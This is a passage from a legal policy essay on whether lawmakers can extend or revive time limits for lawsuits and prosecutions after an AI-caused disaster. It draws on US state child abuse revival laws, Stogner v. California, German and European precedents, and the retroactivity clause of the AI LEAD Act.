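In the chemical-plant example, the leak happens in 2031 and Texas's two-year limit ends the families' claims in 2033. If Texas lawmakers lengthened the limit in 2032, the original period would still be running. The developer would lose only the chance that the families might sue too late. Courts nearly everywhere accept such changes.

If lawmakers waited for the inquiry's findings in 2038, they would have to revive claims that had expired five years earlier. By then the developer might have deleted its records and sold the business to a buyer who had checked that nobody could still sue.

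Lawmakers could also create new liability for past acts. For example, a state could pass a law in 2032 that makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes and apply it to the 2031 leak. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, and owed nothing on the day of the leak, would then owe damages.

Creating a new legal claim can also, in effect, revive an expired one. In 2021 Colorado's legislature gave victims of child sexual abuse a new right to sue institutions over events as far back as 1960. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down in 2023 for cases in which the victim's older claims had already expired.

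### What happened when states reopened old claims

In 1986 New York passed an early, large-scale revival of expired claims after a product disaster. Its courts had counted the three-year limit from exposure to a harmful substance, and as a result many people's claims expired before they fell ill. The legislature adopted a discovery rule and gave people one year to bring expired claims over five substances, including asbestos and DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women, which caused cancer in some of their daughters. The state's highest court upheld the revival in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989).

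The same court went further in 2017, in a case about workers who had cleaned up after the September 11th attacks. Many had missed the short deadlines for claims against public bodies, and in 2009 the legislature gave them another year to sue. The court held that a revival law is valid if it is a reasonable response to an injustice.

The largest experiment with reopening expired claims concerns child sexual abuse. New York's Child Victims Act of 2019 gave people one year to file expired claims, which the state later extended to two. CHILD USA's *The Relative Success of State Windows for Child Sexual Abuse Claims* (2023), from a group that campaigns for such laws, counts 10,857 lawsuits in New York and 1,220 in New Jersey. Where a law let people sue only the abusers, there were few suits, with 20 in Georgia, four in Utah and none in Guam. Guam then allowed claims against institutions too, and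 281 followed.

California's experience since then makes it hard to accept CHILD USA's description of these numbers as "modest and manageable". The group found at least 611 suits from the state's revival period of 2020 to 2022. Los Angeles County alone has agreed to pay more than $5 billion to settle more than 12,000 claims of abuse in foster homes and juvenile halls, and it faces more than 5,000 new ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers reach deal to tweak childhood sex abuse law* (2026). One lawsuit can include hundreds of claimants, which probably explains part of the gap between the two counts. School districts have paid nearly half a billion dollars, and Santa Monica declared a financial crisis over claims of more than $229 million about a single former employee.

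Many private defendants filed for bankruptcy. Six of New York's eight Catholic dioceses did so between 2019 and 2023, as did the Boy Scouts of America in 2020. Maryland's repeal of its time limit took effect on 1 October 2023, and the Archdiocese of Baltimore filed for bankruptcy two days earlier, according to KCIC, a consultancy that handles mass claims. A revival law takes months to pass, so an AI developer would also have time to prepare.

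Lost evidence has been as contentious as the cost. KPBS's *Why sex abuse survivors and broke school districts are at odds* (2026) reports complaints from Californian counties and schools that witnesses and alleged abusers have died and records have disappeared. Survivors' groups answer that governments have archives and staff lawyers, while children don't keep documents to prove an assault. Some claims may also be false. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers vote to change childhood sex abuse law* (2026) reports that nine people told the newspaper they had been paid to sue Los Angeles County, and some of them said they were told to invent their stories.

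On 30 August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 577, which would keep the revived claims but make some of them harder to win. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. Under the bill, claimants over forty would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases, and would have to show that the institution actually knew of the abuse. CalMatters' *School Sex Abuse Bill Going to Newsom* (2026) reports that the same rules would apply to older cases whose records no longer exist. Lawmakers should be careful about copying that last rule for AI, because it would reward a developer for deleting its logs.

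Other states are still reopening claims. CHILD USA's *2026 SOL Tracker* (2026) lists a new one-year period in Arkansas for suits against institutions. Rhode Island's period runs until June 2028, according to *Rhode Island's Look Back Window for Survivors of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, a critical account by the law firm MG+M.

### Why state courts disagree

The US Constitution does little to stop a state from reviving a civil claim. The Supreme Court allowed a revival of old debts in *Campbell v. Holt* (1885), and in *Chase Securities v. Donaldson* (1945) it said that time limits reflect public policy about who may sue and are not a fundamental right of defendants. State constitutions can protect defendants more. In 2025, three state supreme courts ruled on revival laws for child abuse claims. Maine's court struck down its law on 28 January, North Carolina's upheld one on 31 January, and Maryland's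 upheld one on 3 February.

Robert Dupuis says a priest assaulted him in 1961, when he was twelve. His time to sue ended six years after he became an adult, but in 2021 the Maine legislature tried to reopen expired claims like his. In *Robert E. Dupuis et al. v. Roman Catholic Bishop of Portland* (2025), five of the seven judges of the Maine Supreme Judicial Court held that a defendant gains a vested right, which the legislature cannot take back, on the day the time to sue runs out. Maine had lengthened the limit in 1991 and abolished it in 2000, but neither change raised this problem because neither revived expired claims. The judges saw no principled difference on this point between a limitation period and a long-stop.

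That difference decided the Maryland Supreme Court's *Roman Catholic Archbishop of Washington v. John Doe*. The four-justice majority reasoned that a limitation period bars a remedy but leaves the claim in existence, so a legislature can lift the bar. A long-stop removes the claim and gives the defendant immunity, which is a vested right once the period has run out.

The judges then disagreed about which kind of limit Maryland had. A 2017 law had ended claims against institutions twenty years after the victim became an adult, and legislators had labelled this a "statute of repose" in its text. The majority held that it was nevertheless an ordinary limitation period. *Court rules 2023 Child Victims Act is constitutional* reports that Justice Jonathan Biran, dissenting, thought the text "unambiguous". One judge's vote therefore allowed thousands of claims to continue, including those of more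 than 3,000 people suing the state government, according to The Daily Record's *MD Supreme Court narrowly upholds Child Victims Act* (2025). Two months after the ruling, Maryland's legislators lowered the maximum damages for suits filed from June 2025.

This reasoning matters for AI because the long-stops in product liability law run from sale or release, and Maryland's court would treat long-stops of that kind as permanent once they expire. The court looks at several features of a time limit and gives much weight to the event that starts it. It had earlier classed a five-year limit on medical claims as an ordinary limitation period, largely because the five years ran from the injury and not from the doctor's mistake. If a legislature counted the long-stop for AI claims from the accident, as the nuclear treaties do, it might be able to reopen it more easily later.

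Families in Texas would fare worse, because the state's Supreme Court treats a defendant's protection under an expired time limit as a vested right. The legislature therefore could not revive the chemical-plant claims that ended in 2033, whatever the inquiry found in 2038. Illinois takes the same view. California's legislature can revive expired civil claims if it says so clearly.

Some constitutions protect victims in the same way, which limits how far a legislature can help a developer after a disaster. In Maryland, an existing claim is a form of property. In *Robinson v. Crown Cork & Seal* (2010), the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply a new law that would have ended a widow's pending asbestos suit. If a state passed a bill like SB 3444 after an AI disaster, the families could make similar arguments to keep their existing claims.

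### Why expired criminal charges stay expired

Time limits are much harder to change after the fact for prosecutors than for families. In 1993 California allowed prosecutions for child sexual abuse after the time limit had expired if the victim had reported the abuse, independent evidence supported the report and the case began within a year of the report. In 1998 a grand jury charged Marion Stogner over acts between 1955 and 1973. The time limit for those crimes had been three years, so it had expired at least 22 years earlier.

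By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stogner v. California* (2003) held that the charge violated the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which are criminal laws that apply unfairly to past conduct. Justice Stephen Breyer gave several reasons for the majority:

- It is unfair for a state to tell people that they are safe and then prosecute them. Someone who believes the danger has passed may stop keeping proof of innocence.
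- A decision from 1798 lists the kinds of law that the ban covers. One kind makes a crime greater than it was when someone committed it, and the majority read this to include punishing a person whom the law could no longer punish at all.
- A time limit amounts to a rule that no quantity of evidence is enough to convict after a certain date. Removing it lowers the amount of proof the state needs.
- Legislators and courts had long assumed that the ban applied. In 1867 even fierce opponents of the defeated South rejected a bill to revive expired treason charges against Jefferson Davis, its former president.

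Justice Anthony Kennedy replied for the minority that the California law did not change the crime or its punishment, and that Stogner knew his acts were criminal when he committed them. Kennedy also pointed out that only four of the majority's 22 precedents had needed to decide the question.

The majority expressly said that its ruling did not affect extensions of unexpired limits. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress doubled the limit for many bank crimes to ten years and applied the change to past crimes that prosecutors could still charge. Congress could do the same after an AI disaster, but it might have to act quickly. If a developer committed a federal crime by lying about a safety test in 2027, the usual five-year limit would expire in 2032, so Congress would have about a year after the chemical-plant leak to extend it.

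Civil penalties fall between the two. The ex post facto ban applies to them only if they amount to punishment, which courts rarely find, so a legislature that revived fines whose time limit had expired would face a legal challenge with an uncertain outcome.

### Retrospective changes in Europe

European courts make a similar distinction in criminal cases. In April 1965, weeks before most Nazi murders would have become too old to prosecute, West Germany's parliament decided that the twenty-year limit had not started running until the end of 1949. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1969, reasoning that the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment covers whether an act was a crime, not how long prosecutors may pursue it.

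A legal mistake is hard to correct once a time limit has expired. In 1968 West Germany's parliament changed the rules on punishing accomplices in what looked like a technical reform. As a side effect, the time limit for prosecuting many officials who had helped organise Nazi murders was treated as having expired in 1960. A large case against officials of the Reich Security Main Office collapsed, and abolishing the time limit for murder in 1979 did not revive those charges.

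The European Court of Human Rights accepted an extension of the time limit for prosecution in *Coëme and Others v. Belgium* (2000), where the original limit had not expired before it was extended. In 2022 it advised Armenia's highest court that the European Convention on Human Rights forbids reviving a prosecution after the limit has expired, even for torture.

Lawmakers have more freedom to change time limits for civil claims after the harm has happened. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that workers with lung disease from industrial dust had lost their claims before they could have known they were ill. Parliament changed the rule within months and applied the change to past injuries. But when the widow of an electricity worker sued over asbestos he had breathed until 1943, the House of Lords held in 1987 that Parliament had not clearly revived her kind of claim.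 British courts will apply a law that revives expired claims, but they read it narrowly.

When Scotland removed the time limit for childhood abuse claims in 2017, it revived expired claims except those for abuse before September 1964. An older final deadline had extinguished those claims entirely, and ministers thought that recreating them would probably breach defendants' human rights. The government later opened a payment scheme that covers these survivors. Swiss lawmakers similarly set up a fund for asbestos victims instead of reviving expired claims.

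As a general rule in French law, a longer time limit does not help anyone whose time has already run out. The EU's new product liability directive is also not retroactive. Member states cannot change its time limits, so the EU would have to amend the directive after a disaster. The new directive took more than two years from the European Commission's proposal to the final text.

### The AI LEAD Act and harm before its passage

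Section 501 of Durbin and Hawley's bill, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, would apply the act to any suit filed on or after the day it becomes law, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier. The bill would create new liability for past releases, including strict liability for defects, and give families a new deadline of four years from discovery, even if their state claims have expired.

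Suppose a child in Texas died in March 2025 and the parents found the chatbot's messages that month. They would have until March 2027 to sue under state law. If Congress passed the bill in January 2028, they could sue under federal law until March 2029, four years after they found the messages. Parents who learned the same facts in 2022 would gain nothing, because their four years would have ended in 2026. The discovery rule therefore keeps the bill from reopening every old case. The main exception is people who learned the facts as children, since their four years start at eighteen.

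State constitutions do not bind Congress, so a developer could not rely on a vested right under one. It would have to argue that the act violates the federal guarantee of due process. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg has raised "potential due process and fairness concerns" about the clause.

The objection has some support in Supreme Court decisions. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of retired miners, although the company had left the coal business about thirty years earlier. Four of them called the law a taking of property, and the fifth called it a breach of due process. *Danzer v. Gulf & Ship Island Railroad* (1925) held that Congress could not revive a claim if the expired time limit had ended the liability itself and not just the right to sue. Later decisions have read *Danzer* narrowly, but a developer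 whose state long-stop had already run out would cite it.

The better precedent for the bill is *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976). The Court let Congress make coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. Congress needed only a rational purpose, and spreading the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work met that test. Lower courts have used the same reasoning to uphold liability for hazardous waste that companies dumped before the 1980 cleanup law. The Court also requires Congress to state clearly that a law applies to past events, and Section 501 does so.

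In *Turner Elkhorn*, however, the justices said they would hesitate to approve liability for past conduct if its purpose were deterrence, since liability can't deter conduct that has already happened. The findings in the U.S. Senate's text of the AI bill list "incentivizing safety" first among the benefits of product liability and don't mention compensating victims, though they do mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. Congress could strengthen the clause by adding a finding that the act is meant to compensate people already harmed.

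Negligence claims over past harm would probably survive a challenge, because every state already required reasonable care and the act would mainly change the court and the deadline. Strict liability is easier to challenge where a state had treated software as a service, since the developer may have had no such liability when it released the model. The civil penalties are the most vulnerable to challenge, because Section 501 does not exclude conduct from before the act passed, and a court might well treat a large penalty for that conduct as punishment.

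### What can wait until after a disaster

The table sets out what a legislature could still change, using the American and European decisions above.

| Rule | While the time is still running | After the time has run out |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation period for damages | Can extend it | Depends on the constitution: New York, California, Maryland and North Carolina allow revival; Maine, Texas and Illinois do not |
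| Long-stop counted from release | Can usually extend it | Barred in Maryland and Maine; open to challenge elsewhere |
| Time limit for criminal charges | Can extend it | Barred in the United States and under the European Convention |
| Strict liability for an earlier release | Congress probably can impose it to compensate victims | Weaker still if the developer's older liability has also expired |
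| Punitive damages for an earlier release | Doubtful | Doubtful |

An ordinary limitation period is the safest part of the law to leave until after a disaster, because the disaster usually starts it. After a sudden disaster, legislators know at once that people have died, and they have at least a year before the first claims expire. In the week after the chemical-plant leak, they could, without waiting for investigators, lengthen every time limit for its victims by ten years, including the limits on claims against companies nobody had yet identified. Few courts would object, even in Maine or Texas.

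A long-stop can expire before a hidden flaw has killed anyone, so nobody will have had a reason to extend it. Legislators who want to be able to reopen expired claims should therefore provide for this when they write the long-stop. They could count it from the accident, or state in the law that its expiry creates no vested right. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause for AI, but it would at least make it harder for a developer to argue that it had relied on a promise of immunity.

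Legislators also have to get criminal limits right in advance for offences that may go unnoticed for years, such as falsifying a safety test. The time limit for manslaughter usually runs from the death, so they would have a few years to change it. Punitive damages have to be authorised in advance too, because the US Supreme Court said in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that imposing them for past conduct would raise a serious constitutional question. Weil's plan to use them in small cases would therefore have to become law before the developer released its model.

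Political opposition may be a bigger obstacle than constitutional law. New York's Child Victims Act took thirteen years to pass after it was first introduced in 2006, and Congress did not reopen the fund for victims of the September 11th attacks until 2011. A large AI developer would lobby against a revival law as hard as churches and insurers lobbied against the Child Victims Act, and victims would be seeking money from a company that might employ thousands of people in the state.

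A revival law can also make a developer more careful in 2027 only if the developer expects it, and a company that gives little weight to a lawsuit that is sure to come in 2045 will give even less to one that is merely possible. Nor can the law recover logs or models that the developer has already deleted. Legislators can require developers to keep these records now, at little cost, and decide later who may use them in court. Insurance may also be missing by then. Dioceses could pay part of their revived claims from occurrence policies they had bought decades earlier, but a developer whose policies exclude AI will have no such coverage.
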